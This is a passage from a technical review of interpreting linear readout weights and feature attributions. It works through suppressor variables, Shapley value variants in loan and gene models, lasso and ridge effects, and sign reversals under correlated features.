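In matrix form, the pattern is the covariance matrix of the features times the weights, divided by the variance of the output. In the example with s and d, x₁ has a variance of 5, x₂ has a variance of 4, and their covariance is 4. Multiplying the covariance matrix by the weights gives 5 × 1 + 4 × (−1) = 1 for x₁ and 4 × 1 + 4 × (−1) = 0 for x₂. The output has a variance of 1, so the pattern is (1, 0), which is how much of s each feature contains.

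For a linear discriminant, a standard classifier that assumes the same covariance in both classes, the result is even simpler. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, write its weights as w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋), where Σ is the covariance matrix and μ₊ and μ₋ are the class means. Multiplying by Σ gives

Σw = ΣΣ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋) = μ₊ − μ₋

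The pattern is the difference between the class means. (If Σ is the covariance within each class and the pattern uses the covariance of all the data, the result changes only by a constant factor.) Anyone could compute this difference without training a classifier, so in this case the pattern describes the data and does not show how the classifier extracts the signal.

If the sensor for x₂ fails and always reads zero, the readout's output becomes s + d and its mean squared error rises from 0 to 4. Always predicting the average label would give an error of 1. An engineer could have seen this dependence on x₂ from its weight of −1, but not from its entry of zero in the pattern. The pattern can also have non-zero entries for features that the readout doesn't use. If a third feature equals s plus some noise, the best readout gives it a weight of zero because x₁ − x₂ already predicts the label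 perfectly, but its entry in the pattern is 1. A sparse readout with 20 non-zero weights can therefore have a pattern with thousands of non-zero entries.

Neuroscientists still use the conversion. In *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain*, Yadav, Romero and colleagues (2026) applied it to classifiers of magnetic brain recordings from 28 people before comparing brain regions. They used only the size of each entry because its sign can depend on choices such as how to label the classes.

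### Which explanation methods credit the suppressor

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* tests whether common explanation methods lead to the same mistake as reading raw weights. Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023) created artificial 8 × 8 pixel images in two classes. The class signal appears in the upper left and lower left corners. A disturbance unrelated to the class appears in the upper left and upper right, and correlated noise covers the whole image. The upper right corner can therefore help a classifier remove the disturbance from the upper left, even though the upper right contains no information about the class.

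They used five signal strengths, including none, and generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images. They trained logistic classifiers on 800 images from each dataset and applied the explanation methods to these classifiers. They scored each method by how well it ranked the pixels with a class signal above the others, using the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking.

With the strongest signal, the classifiers were almost perfectly accurate, but the median score levelled off at around 0.6 for LIME and for two methods that shuffle one feature and measure how much performance drops. SHAP did moderately well, and the activation pattern and a related measure, FIRM, came close to 1. The raw weights also gave importance to the upper right corner, and some methods gave it far more importance than the lower left, which contained only signal.

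The benchmark counts a pixel as important only if it has a statistical relation to the class, which favours methods that measure this relation, such as the activation pattern. Wilming and colleagues are open about this choice. They distinguish features that influence a model from features related to the target, and they place the suppressor only in the first group. A low score is therefore evidence that a method is unreliable for learning about the data, but not that it describes the classifier wrongly.

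*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives formulas for the importance that XAI methods assign to a suppressor in a two-feature classification problem. The table below shows the values that some of these methods give for the readout x₁ − x₂. The last row assumes that s and d are normally distributed.

| Method | x₁ | x₂ |
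|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1 | −1 |
| Rise in squared error when the weight becomes zero | 5 | 4 |
| Rise in squared error when the feature's values are shuffled | 10 | 8 |
| Activation pattern | 1 | 0 |
| FIRM (how much the average output varies with the feature) | 0.45 | 0 |

The rows about squared error matter because researchers often test explanations by removing a feature and checking whether the model gets worse. Removing x₂ makes this readout much worse, so an explanation that ranks x₂ highly passes the test. Wong and colleagues' test, which kept only a layer's largest weights, likewise can show that the sparse layer needs a feature, but not that the feature is related to the class.

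Wilming and colleagues also found that LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients (a method that adds up a model's sensitivity along a path between two inputs) assign importance to the suppressor. So do counterfactual explanations, which give the smallest change to an input that would alter the decision. In the blood pressure example, a patient following such an explanation would have to lower their blood pressure and get older. The methods that gave the suppressor zero importance all used the correlations in the training data, whereas many of the others used only the model.

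### Saying what an explanation is for

*Explainable AI needs formalization*, which first appeared in 2024 under a different title, builds on these results to criticize how explanation methods are developed. Researchers usually invent a method and demonstrate it without stating what users may conclude from its output. Haufe and colleagues want them to formally define what users need to know before designing a method, then test the method on data with known answers. They propose one formal requirement, the statistical association property, which states that any feature a method identifies as important must be statistically associated with the target.

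They argue that an explanation needs this property to be useful for checking models, making scientific discoveries or choosing what to change in the world. The argument is convincing for discovery, because a biologist who follows up a suppressor gene will find no link to the disease. It is weaker for checking models, because an engineer worried about a failing sensor and a developer who wants to delete unused inputs both need to know about x₂. The paper mentions that developer as someone with a different need, so its demand for a stated purpose is easier to accept than its demand for a single property for every purpose.

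Haufe and colleagues accept that sparsity leaves fewer features to investigate in a linear model, but they point out that any feature with a non-zero weight could still be a suppressor.

Gjølbye and colleagues tried to extend the activation pattern to non-linear models with PatternLocal. This method first fits a simple linear model around one input, as LIME does. It then regresses the features of nearby training examples on the linear model's output. Using that output instead of the true label keeps the explanation tied to the model. In a small test, the label depended on the product of two signals, each mixed with a disturbance, and a third feature contained only the disturbance. LIME and two similar methods gave the third feature substantial importance on average, while PatternLocal gave it almost none.

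Another test of PatternLocal used artificial images in which the class depends on small block shapes against background noise. PatternLocal did better than the other explanation methods when the shapes could move and rotate. But with correlated background noise, it was no better than simple edge-detection filters, and sometimes worse. An edge filter does not use the classifier, so a good score on this benchmark does not show that an explanation describes the model. PatternLocal also needs enough training examples near the input being explained, and it works best when the inputs line up with one another, as brain scans do.

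### A sign change that collinearity checks would miss

The usual check for correlated features is the variance inflation factor, 1 / (1 − R²), where R² is the share of one feature's variance that the other features explain. Analysts often start to worry when the factor reaches 5 or 10. It is 5 in the example with s and d, so an analyst might notice the problem there, but a weight can change sign when the factor is much lower.

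In *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases*, Houghton, Zhou and Pluth (2026) studied whether language models store common phrases such as "pick up" as single units. One of their models was Whisper, which turns speech into text. They trained a linear classifier to recognise "up" from Whisper's internal activations and applied it to "up" in 1,460 phrases. They then regressed the classifier's score on how frequent each phrase is and how predictable "up" is after the verb. The two predictors correlate at 0.31, with a variance inflation factor of only 1.10.

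For one version of the classifier, applied to the part of Whisper that produces the text, frequency had a coefficient of −0.09 without predictability in the regression and +0.05 with it. The coefficient of predictability went from −0.40 to −0.78. The formula for β₁ explains how the sign can change. When both features have correlations of the same sign with the outcome, the weaker one's weight reverses if

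r₁₂ > r_weak / r_strong

The score's correlation was −0.022 with frequency and −0.129 with predictability, so the threshold is about 0.17, well below 0.31. The variance inflation factor can't be used to detect this because it depends only on the correlation between the predictors, not on how either relates to the outcome.

Houghton and colleagues checked ten cases, and three crossed their threshold, but they call only this one suppression. In the other two, frequency had a positive coefficient both alone and alongside predictability, so its sign did not reverse. Even in this case the evidence is weak, since the 95% intervals for frequency include zero in both regressions (−0.18 to 0.01, and −0.11 to 0.22). Frequent phrases may also get lower scores only because they are more predictable, in which case the coefficient near zero would be the better estimate of what frequency adds. The example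 shows how easily a weak predictor's coefficient can change sign, but it concerns a regression that explains a classifier's scores, not the classifier's own weights.

A low variance inflation factor limits pure suppression between two features. If x₂ has no correlation with the label, the variance explained by both features equals the variance explained by x₁ alone multiplied by the factor. In the example, x₁ alone explains 20% and the factor is 5, so both features together explain 100%. At a factor of 1.10, a pure suppressor could add at most a tenth of what the other feature explains alone.

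### What the L1 penalty does to a suppressor

A sparse readout might be expected to drop a feature that has no correlation with the label. Whether it does depends on the strength of the penalty. For the example with s and d, the lasso minimises

½ E(y − w₁x₁ − w₂x₂)² + λ(|w₁| + |w₂|)

where E is the average over the data. At λ = 1 or more, both weights are zero. Just below 1, only x₁ enters, with w₁ = (1 − λ)/5. The prediction error is then s − w₁(s + d), which contains some of the disturbance because x₁ does. The covariance of x₂ with this error is −4w₁. So although x₂ has no relation to the label, it does have a relation to the readout's mistakes.

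A feature enters the lasso model when the absolute value of its covariance with the error reaches λ. For x₂, this happens when 4(1 − λ)/5 = λ, which gives λ = 4/9. At that point w₁ is only 1/9. For smaller penalties, w₁ = 1 − 2λ and w₂ = −1 + 9λ/4.

| λ | Weight of x₁ | Weight of x₂ | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 4/9 | 0.11 | 0 | 16% |
| 0.2 | 0.60 | −0.55 | 83% |
| 0.1 | 0.80 | −0.78 | 96% |
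| 0 | 1 | −1 | 100% |

The lasso leaves out the suppressor only when the readout explains at most 16% of the variance. Standardising the features first makes little difference, since x₂ then enters at 47% of the λ at which x₁ enters, instead of 44%. Choosing λ for held-out accuracy would keep the suppressor here, even with a preference for sparser models like that of Wong and colleagues.

A strict limit on the number of features does remove the suppressor. If the readout can use only one feature, the best choice is x₁ with a weight of 0.2. That weight correctly reflects x₁'s positive relation to the label. But the readout now explains 20% of the variance instead of 100%, and most of its output is disturbance.

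### Suppressors among learned features

None of these studies measured suppression in a readout over concept scores or sparse autoencoder latents. Their evidence comes from constructed examples, artificial images, brain recordings and the regression on Whisper's scores. It is therefore unknown how often suppressors get large weights in sparse readouts over learned features. A network trained together with its final layer could remove a disturbance before that layer, leaving less for the readout to cancel, but it doesn't have to.

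Suppose a bird classifier uses the concept scores "black wing" and "dark photograph", and the "black wing" score rises a little whenever a photograph is dark. A good readout for "crow" could then give "dark photograph" a negative weight to correct for this, even if crows are just as common in dark photographs as in bright ones. Even if both concepts had accurate names, the weight would mislead readers about when crows appear.

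Anyone who has fitted a readout already has the data needed to look for suppressors. For each feature with a non-zero weight, the analyst can compare the standardised weight with the difference in the feature's average between the two classes. A large weight with almost no difference suggests a suppressor. Refitting the readout without that feature shows whether it was helping, and the features whose weights change most are probably the ones it was correcting. In practice the difference will rarely be exactly zero. Wilming and colleagues expect real suppressors to have some small association with the label, and it is not clear how much credit a correct explanation should give them.

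## A loan model and a gene model: explaining the model or explaining the data

How much credit a feature deserves depends on the purpose of the explanation. A rejected loan applicant wants to know what the lender's model did with the application. A biologist who fits a model to gene measurements wants to learn about a disease, and the model is only a tool for that. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) use linear models to compare these two cases and argue that they call for different ways of assigning credit.

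### Two ways to leave a feature out

The comparison uses Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a group's earnings among its members. Here the features are the members and the model's output is the earnings. The features join one at a time in some order, and each gets credit for how much it changes the expected output when it joins. The Shapley value is the average of this credit over all possible orders:

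φᵢ = (1/M!) Σ_R [v(S_R ∪ {i}) − v(S_R)]

M is the number of features, R is an order in which the features join, S_R is the set of features that join before feature i, and v(S) is the expected output when only the features in S are known.

To compute v(S), we have to choose values for the unknown features. The interventional version draws them without regard to the known ones, which breaks any correlation between the two groups. The observational version draws them from inputs that share the known values. If a person is known to be two metres tall, the observational version draws weights typical of people that tall, while the interventional version draws from the weights of everyone. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, note that the two versions agree only when the features are independent. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*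 (2026) reports that recent releases of widely used Shapley software default to the interventional version.

In a linear model, a feature's interventional Shapley value is its weight times its distance from the mean:

φᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ)

This is the ordinary contribution of a feature after shifting its mean to zero, as Wong and colleagues did before fitting their sparse layer.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, show that three common axioms lead to the same kind of formula. Completeness requires the credits to add up to the difference between the model's outputs on this input and on a chosen baseline input. Sensitivity requires zero credit for a feature that never affects the output. Linearity requires the credits for a sum of models to be the sum of the credits for each. A linear model is a sum of one-feature models wⱼxⱼ and a constant. In each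 one-feature model, the other features get zero credit by sensitivity, so by completeness feature j gets the whole difference, wⱼ(xⱼ − x′ⱼ), where x′ⱼ is its baseline value. By linearity, this is also feature j's credit in the full model.

The axioms do not determine the baseline. A baseline of zero gives the contribution wⱼxⱼ, and a baseline equal to the mean gives the formula of Chen and colleagues. Taimeskhanov and Garreau consider completeness and sensitivity too restrictive, because these two axioms push the attributions for any smooth, nearly linear model towards its slope times its input. When they keep only linearity, the weight wⱼ alone also becomes a possible attribution for a linear model. The derivation therefore supports contributions only for someone who accepts all three axioms.

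Observational Shapley values violate sensitivity. Chen and colleagues use the model x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃, where every feature has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and explain the input (1, 1, 1). When the features are independent, observational and interventional Shapley values both give credits of 1, 2 and 3. Suppose instead that x₂ and x₃ have a correlation of 0.8. If x₂ is added before x₃, it contributes 2 directly and another 2.4 by raising the expected value of x₃ by 0.8, for a total of 4.4. If it is added after x₃, it contributes only 0.4, because knowing x₃ has already raised the expected value of x₂ to 0.8. The observational credit for x₂ is the average, 2.4, and the same calculation gives x₃ a credit of 2.6. The interventional credits are still 2 and 3.

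A feature can get credit even when the model doesn't use it. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model on US health survey data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. The model didn't use body-mass index (BMI), so BMI's interventional value was zero for everyone. When they included BMI in the explanation, its observational values were not zero, and the other features became relatively less important. To see why, suppose a model uses only waist circumference, with a weight of 1, and BMI has a correlation of 0.8 with it. For someone one standard deviation above the mean on both, the observational values are 0.4 for BMI and 0.6 for waist circumference.

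This credit would mislead someone who wanted to know which inputs the model uses. It could help an auditor who suspects that a model has inferred a protected attribute from other features, although Chen and colleagues acknowledge that checking the correlations directly would also work.

### The loan model

For the loan case, Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression to predict defaults at LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. They ranked each applicant's features twice, once by interventional Shapley values and once by observational ones. Then they replaced up to ten features with their means, one after another in ranked order, and recorded the model's predicted log odds of default after each change. The log odds fell much further with the interventional ranking.

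Setting a feature to its mean lowers the log odds by exactly wᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), which is its interventional Shapley value. Setting features to their means in order of this value, largest first, therefore guarantees the biggest possible reduction at every step. The experiment adds evidence that the choice of ranking matters on real data, where an applicant who follows the observational ranking may change features that have little or no weight in the model.

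US credit rules have long accepted a similar calculation. A lender that rejects an applicant must give the principal reasons, and *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) traces two suggested methods for choosing them to an official interpretation from 1985. The current text, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to be factors that the lender's system scored. That rules out citing an unused feature, such as BMI in the health model. One accepted method is to pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for all applicants. In a linear scorecard, a factor's score is its weight times its value, so if a high score means a good applicant, this shortfall is the interventional Shapley value with the sign reversed.

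The other method uses the average among applicants who just passed, which can change the reasons even when the weights stay the same. Suppose an applicant gets 20 points for credit history and 30 for income. If the averages for all applicants are 35 and 40, credit history has the larger shortfall, 15 points against 10. If the averages for those who just passed are 24 and 38, income has the larger shortfall, 8 points against 4. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, favour a comparison close to the approval threshold, because the notice should show applicants where they fell short of approval. The choice of method depends on the purpose of the notice.

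### The gene model

To test the biologist's case on data with known causes, Chen and colleagues took real measurements of the activity of 1,000 genes in patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, and picked 40 of the genes at random. They simulated each patient's response to a drug as the sum of those 40 genes' activity plus random noise. They then fitted a lasso to predict the response and ranked the genes by the average size of their Shapley values. The observational ranking included more of the true causes at each position in the list than the interventional one, and both did better than a random order.

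The lasso tends to keep only one of several correlated genes. If it leaves out a true cause, that gene gets a weight of zero and an interventional value of zero for every patient, just like a gene with no connection to the drug. Its observational value can still be high if it correlates with a gene that the lasso kept. But a gene that merely correlates with a true cause can also have a high observational value, so spreading credit among correlated genes also moves some genes that aren't causes up the ranking. In this experiment, spreading credit helped more than it hurt. That could differ for a real drug, whose causes may not be additive, equally strong, or randomly distributed among the correlated groups.

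Chen and colleagues also tried an elastic net, which shares weight among correlated genes during fitting. With interventional values, the elastic net recovered more true causes than the lasso, and they judge this combination about as effective as the lasso with observational values. Tuning and fitting the elastic net took seconds, while calculating the observational values took six hours on a laptop. A biologist who plans to read the weights can therefore get much of the benefit of observational values by choosing a different penalty.

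A lasso weight of zero is thus enough for an applicant to conclude that changing the feature won't affect the score, but not for a biologist to conclude that a gene is irrelevant to the disease.

In genomics, van de Wiel, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) take up this argument in *How important are the genes to explain the outcome*. They use observational values to study relapse in 845 people with colorectal cancer, partly because Chen and colleagues found that the interventional version is a poor substitute in sparse models. They also assume that genes can affect survival through disease stage, so they average only over orders in which the genes are added before disease stage. In one simulation, this restriction raised the genes' importance from half that of another variable to twice that. Both calculations used the same model and data, so the difference came from prior knowledge about biology.

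Without such knowledge, observational values can mislead about the data despite being called "true to the data", because they can give credit to a suppressor. In *cc-Shapley*, Martin and Haufe (2026) give the example of a patient who eats breakfast before a blood glucose test for diabetes. A large breakfast makes a high reading weaker evidence of diabetes, so it gets a negative observational value even though it does not prevent diabetes.

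### Reversing one decision

An applicant may care less about a full ranking than about the smallest set of changes that would have led to approval. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse and Faithful Explanations Without Sparse Models*, call the size of this set the Sparse Explanation Value (SEV). They compare the applicant with a reference, such as the average of the people who get the opposite decision, and count how many features must move to their reference values to reverse the decision. A second version starts from the reference and counts the fewest applicant values needed to produce the applicant's decision.

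One of their examples is a high-risk applicant who rents, wants more than $10,000 and has a high-school education. The low-risk reference applicant has a mortgage, wants $5,000 to $10,000 and has a bachelor's degree. Changing the reference applicant's loan to the larger amount is enough to make them high-risk, so one feature can produce the decision. Reversing the decision for the original applicant takes two changes, for example to the housing and the loan amount.

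For a linear model, the count comes directly from the contributions. Suppose a score above zero means rejection, and an applicant's score is 1.2. If replacing the applicant's credit history with the reference value would lower the score by 1.5, that one change is enough to reverse the rejection, even if the model has a hundred other non-zero weights.

Sun and colleagues found that such short reasons are common. On a German credit dataset, a logistic regression with a ridge penalty used up to all 20 features, but reversing a decision took an average of 1.74 changes, or 1.29 with an L1 penalty. On US census data about income, a lasso-type model with 87.9% of its weights at zero needed an average of 1.95 features to produce a decision from the reference. Two models they trained specifically to have short reasons needed an average of 1.00, though none of their weights were zero, and their accuracy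 was still about 84% to 85%. A single decision can therefore have a short and correct reason even if the model is not sparse.

The features that a short reason of this kind omits may still have brought the score close to the threshold, and a reader can't use the reason to predict the next applicant's result, as they could with a sparse formula. The reason also depends on which features are allowed to change. When Sun and colleagues ruled out changes to age and gender in a model of reoffending, no combination of other changes could reverse 34.4% of the high-risk predictions. Retraining the model reduced that share to about 3% but lowered accuracy from 68% to 65%. They warn that excluding features can hide a model's bias, because those features can no longer appear as reasons.

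In a linear model, changing the features with the largest contributions reverses a decision in the fewest changes. This can fail when features interact. Shanklin and colleagues describe an applicant whose short credit history and high credit use raise the log odds of default by 4, but only when both are present. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Interventional Shapley values split the 4 equally, giving credit history and credit use 2 each, so a notice with two reasons would name late payments and inquiries. But correcting either the credit history or the credit use would remove the full 4.

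### Changes that nobody can make

Replacing one feature at a time can describe people who don't exist. In *Improving Decision Sparsity*, Sun, Wang and Rudin (2024) give the example of telling a 21-year-old that 15 years of credit history instead of three would have changed the decision. That history would have had to begin at age six. They propose using several references, so that each applicant is compared with a more similar person.

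For a linear model, the calculation is still correct in such a case because the weights are the same everywhere, but the advice is useless. A non-linear model may also behave unpredictably on impossible inputs. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) plots the inputs that the interventional version generates for two correlated features and finds some of them far outside the training data. *Stability theory of game-theoretic group feature explanations for machine learning models* (2021) shows that interventional explanations can be unstable across models when features depend on one another. For instance, if two features are almost identical, two models may make nearly the same predictions while each uses a different one. The interventional version then gives all the credit to whichever feature the model uses, while the observational version splits it about equally between the two features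 in both models. An explanation that is true to the model can therefore depend on which feature the model happened to use when it was fitted.

Learned features add another difficulty, because nobody can change one directly in the world. Editing a photograph may alter many features at once. Suppose a readout gives "striped wing" a weight of 2 and "patterned feathers" a weight of −1. Painting over the stripes might lower the first feature by 1 and the second by 0.8. The score would then fall by 1.2, rather than the 2 expected from the weight of "striped wing" alone.

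Researchers with access to the network can overwrite a feature's value inside it. If the readout is the last step, the score changes by exactly the weight times the change in the feature, though there may be no real photograph that produces that combination of features. If the original network has more layers after the feature, the result is harder to interpret. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that common ways of overwriting internal values often produce states that the network doesn't reach on natural inputs. Some of these states are harmless, but others activate pathways that are normally dormant.

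Liu (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested this by planting hidden pathways in language models. The pathways were inactive on every benchmark prompt, but some interventions produced the expected answer through them. Checks that measured how far the altered state was from natural ones did not reliably detect these cases, and on a task about gender they did worse than chance, with areas under the ROC curve of 0.21 to 0.46. Getting the expected answer after overwriting a feature is therefore weak evidence that the network normally uses the feature in the same way.

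Chen and colleagues suggest rewriting models in terms of independent underlying factors. The interventional and observational values would then agree, and changing one factor at a time would no longer create unrealistic inputs. For a readout over learned features, this would require a feature extractor whose outputs vary independently across real inputs.

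## Superconductor and glass data: unstable weights on correlated features

In most real datasets, some features are correlated. When the correlation is strong, a linear regression can predict well and still have weights that nobody can interpret. Sharma, Liu and colleagues (2026) show this on two physics datasets in *The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression*. They knew enough about the features to notice when a pair of weights made no sense.

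The first dataset describes 21,263 superconductors, materials that lose all electrical resistance below a critical temperature. The regression predicts this temperature from 81 features. One is the number of elements in the material, and the other 80 are ten summary statistics (mean, geometric mean, range and so on) for each of eight properties of those elements, such as atomic mass. The second dataset describes 40,000 particles in a simulated glass-forming liquid, and the regression predicts how far each particle will move. Its 60 features are six properties of the particle's surroundings, such as density, each averaged over ten distances. Both datasets therefore contain groups of features that measure almost the same thing.

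Sharma and colleagues set two conditions for reading weights as physical effects. Refitting the model to another sample from the same source should leave each weight about the same. Features that measure nearly the same thing should also get weights of the same sign and similar size.

To test the first condition, they fitted ordinary least squares, with no penalty, to 500 random samples of each dataset. With ten examples per feature (810 superconductors or 600 particles), many weights varied across samples by at least their average size. With 200 examples per feature, the weights varied much less and their averages hardly changed. The models fitted to these larger samples explained 73.5% of the variance in critical temperature and 73.9% of the variance in particle movement on test data, within 0.3 percentage points of their training results, so they were not overfitting.

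The larger models still failed the second condition. In the superconductor data, the mean and geometric mean of atomic mass are strongly correlated, and both correlate with critical temperature in the same direction, but their weights had opposite signs. In the glass data, the weights alternated between positive and negative as the averaging distance grew.

The second condition is a physicist's expectation, and correct weights can violate it. Density averaged over a short distance is a similar feature to density averaged over a slightly longer one, but the difference between them contains information about how density changes further out, which might affect movement. If it does, weights with opposite signs would be correct. Together they would describe the effect of the difference between the two features, but someone who read them one at a time would see two large, contradictory effects.

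### How two similar features get opposite signs

Two features are enough to show the mechanism. Let both features and the label have a mean of zero and a variance of one. R₁ and R₂ are the features' correlations with the label, and r is their correlation with each other. Least squares chooses weights that leave an error uncorrelated with either feature, which gives two equations:

R₁ = w₁ + r w₂

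R₂ = r w₁ + w₂

Subtracting r times the second equation from the first removes w₂, and exchanging the indices removes w₁. This gives the formulas already used for suppressor variables:

w₁ = (R₁ − r R₂) / (1 − r²),  w₂ = (R₂ − r R₁) / (1 − r²)

Suppose r = 0.95 and R₁ = 0.50. If R₂ = 0.45, the weights are 0.74 and −0.26. If R₂ = 0.48, they are 0.45 and 0.05. A change of 0.03 in one correlation turns a substantial negative weight into a small positive one, while the variance explained goes from 25.6% to 25.0%. The first pair of weights would still explain 24.1% of the variance in data from the second case.

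Adding and subtracting the two equations shows which part of the answer is unstable:

w₁ + w₂ = (R₁ + R₂) / (1 + r),  w₁ − w₂ = (R₁ − R₂) / (1 − r)

The sum of the weights is 0.49 in the first case and 0.50 in the second. The difference falls from 1.00 to 0.40, because its formula divides a small number by 0.05. Since the features nearly always rise and fall together, predictions depend mostly on the sum. The data therefore show how much the pair matters, but not how much each feature contributes.

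This example also separates two problems that are easy to confuse. One is sampling noise. The standard error of a weight is approximately the square root of

(unexplained variance / number of examples) × variance inflation factor

and the variance inflation factor is about 10 here. Suppose the true value of R₂ is 0.45, so that the true w₂ is −0.26. With 100 examples, the standard error is 0.28, and different samples will often disagree about the sign. With 10,000 examples it is 0.03, and almost every sample will give a negative weight.

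More data reduces the noise, but the signs stay opposite. With unlimited data, the weights would be exactly 0.74 and −0.26, even though both features correlate positively with the label. As with age in the wage survey, the negative weight is correct only when comparing cases with the same value of the other feature.

### Combinations of features that hardly vary

With more than two features, the eigenvectors of the correlation matrix take the place of the sum and the difference. Each eigenvector gives the coefficients for one combination of the features, and the squares of these coefficients add up to one. The combinations are uncorrelated, and each has a variance equal to its eigenvalue. For two features, the sum divided by √2 has variance 1 + r, and the difference divided by √2 has variance 1 − r.

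If uₖ is an eigenvector, vₖ its eigenvalue and R the list of the features' correlations with the label, the least-squares weights are

w = Σₖ (uₖ·R / vₖ) uₖ

The product uₖ·R is the covariance between the combination and the label. For each combination, least squares divides this covariance by the combination's variance, as if it were the only feature. When the variance is tiny, even a slight covariance produces huge weights.

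In the superconductor data, the eigenvalues range from 31.5 to 0.00005. Moving the weights a distance of 10 along the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue would raise the mean squared error by only 10² × 0.00005 = 0.005, or half a percent of the label's variance. In the glass data, the smallest eigenvalue is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, so the corresponding combination of features is practically constant and the weights can move along it with almost no increase in error.

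These combinations tend to have alternating signs, because subtracting one similar feature from another leaves very little variance. Sharma and colleagues also considered a row of features whose correlation falls steadily with the distance between them. The eigenvectors of its correlation matrix are waves that alternate faster as the eigenvalue gets smaller. They found the same pattern in eigenvectors from both real datasets.

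A large weight can therefore belong to a feature that adds almost no information beyond the other features. In the superconductor model, the weighted mean of atomic radius has one of the largest weights and a variance inflation factor of around 10,000. The other features predict it almost perfectly, so the standard error of its weight is about 100 times what it would be if it were uncorrelated with them.

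### What a ridge penalty changes

In the formula above, a ridge penalty of strength λ replaces 1/vₖ with 1/(vₖ + λ), which removes nearly all of the unstable part of the weights and leaves most of the rest. At λ = 0.1, a combination with a variance of 1 keeps 91% of its least-squares weight, one with a variance of 0.1 keeps half, and the last combination in the superconductor data keeps about 0.05%.

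Sharma and colleagues refitted the small samples with λ = 0.1, which sharply reduced the variation between samples and most of the swings between neighbouring features. They also showed that a ridge version of the variance inflation factor cannot exceed 1/(4λ), because each combination contributes to it in proportion to v/(v + λ)², which is never more than 1/(4λ). A λ of at least 0.025 therefore keeps the factor at 10 or below. Across seven datasets, including wine quality and online news, the largest factor came close to 1/(4λ) over a wide range of penalties.

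The two-feature example shows what the stability costs.

| R₂ | λ | w₁ | w₂ | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0 | 0.74 | −0.26 | 25.6% |
| 0.48 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 25.0% |
| 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.07 | 24.5% |
| 0.48 | 0.1 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 24.8% |

With the penalty, both weights are positive in both cases. These are the weights for unlimited data, so the original −0.26 in the first case was accurate, and ridge replaced it with a more sensible-looking 0.07. The sign changed because ridge penalizes large, uneven weights more than small, evenly spread ones. As λ grows, ridge weights become proportional to the features' separate correlations with the label, which anyone could compute without fitting a model.

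Researchers usually choose the λ that predicts best, but prediction error barely depends on the combinations with small eigenvalues, so it is a poor guide to their weights. With enough data, least squares already predicts well, and the best λ for prediction may be close to zero, where the weights swing most. An earlier study with 276 features, *Interpretability of linear regression models of glassy dynamics* (Sharma, Liu and colleagues, 2026), had found this. As λ varied over several orders of magnitude, the relative sizes of the weights changed erratically while accuracy stayed almost flat. The order of the weights began to settle only at a λ of about 0.1, roughly where accuracy started to fall.

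The same study used the uncorrelated combinations as features, a method called principal component regression. The weights of these combinations do not depend on one another, but each combination mixes all 276 features. One combination had a clear meaning, since its correlation with local density was 0.93 in absolute value. The next three had no obvious physical interpretation.

### Reversing a sign by adding a variable

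Adding a feature can also reverse the sign of another feature's weight, as happened to phrase frequency in the regression on Whisper's scores. Suppose a feature has a correlation of 0.50 with the label, so its weight is 0.50 when it is the only feature. Adding a second feature that has a correlation of 0.60 with the label and 0.90 with the first changes the first feature's weight to (0.50 − 0.54) / 0.19 = −0.21.

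*Sign Hacking with Auxiliary Variable Exploration in the Age of Big Data* (Hu and Yang, 2026) examines whether a dishonest analyst could find such a variable on purpose. Hu and Yang prove that for any fitted regression that leaves some error, there are variables that, when added, reverse any chosen set of signs and preserve the others. As the analyst tries more independent candidates that point in sufficiently varied directions, the probability of finding one approaches 1. The reversed weights can even be statistically significant.

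Their simulations show how much this depends on sample size. The true model had two positive weights, and the analyst searched up to 100 million columns of random numbers for one that would make the first weight negative and keep the second positive. With 20 examples, true weights of 0.2 and a correlation of 0.1 between the features, the search always succeeded. With 100 examples and true weights of 0.5, it never succeeded at correlations of 0.1 or 0.5, and it succeeded in 11% of trials at 0.9. The reversed weight was statistically significant in fewer than 1% of reversals, but a search this large can produce millions of reversals to choose from.

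Hu and Yang also used real measurements of gene activity in the eyes of 120 rats. They started with a regression on 24 probes (each measures the activity of one gene) and searched 19,007 others for variables that would reverse a chosen weight. For five of the 24 probes, they found between 282 and 1,761 such variables each.

These counts are less alarming than they look, because the original signs could be very uncertain. One of the five probes had a weight of 0.022 with a standard error of 0.125. Adding the best-fitting extra variable to the full regression changed the weight to −0.006, but neither estimate differed meaningfully from zero. When it was the only probe in the regression, its weight was −0.687. The data strongly supported a negative association between this probe and the outcome, but did not determine the sign of its weight when the other 23 probes were included.

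The same thing can happen without dishonesty when thousands of learned features are available. A designer who adds neurons or latents to a readout until the explanation looks reasonable is also searching over the signs of its weights. Large training sets and choosing features by predictive accuracy both make chance reversals unlikely. Hu and Yang ran the lasso on the candidates 50 times, and only 1% to 5% of the sign-reversing variables were ever selected.

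They also recommend repeating a suspicious regression on independent data. This can expose a sign reversal caused by a coincidence in the first sample, but not one caused by a lasting correlation, because each sign is correct for its own set of features and both will replicate. An explanation of a readout therefore has to list the other features in the model, because a weight's sign depends on them.

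### How strongly learned features correlate

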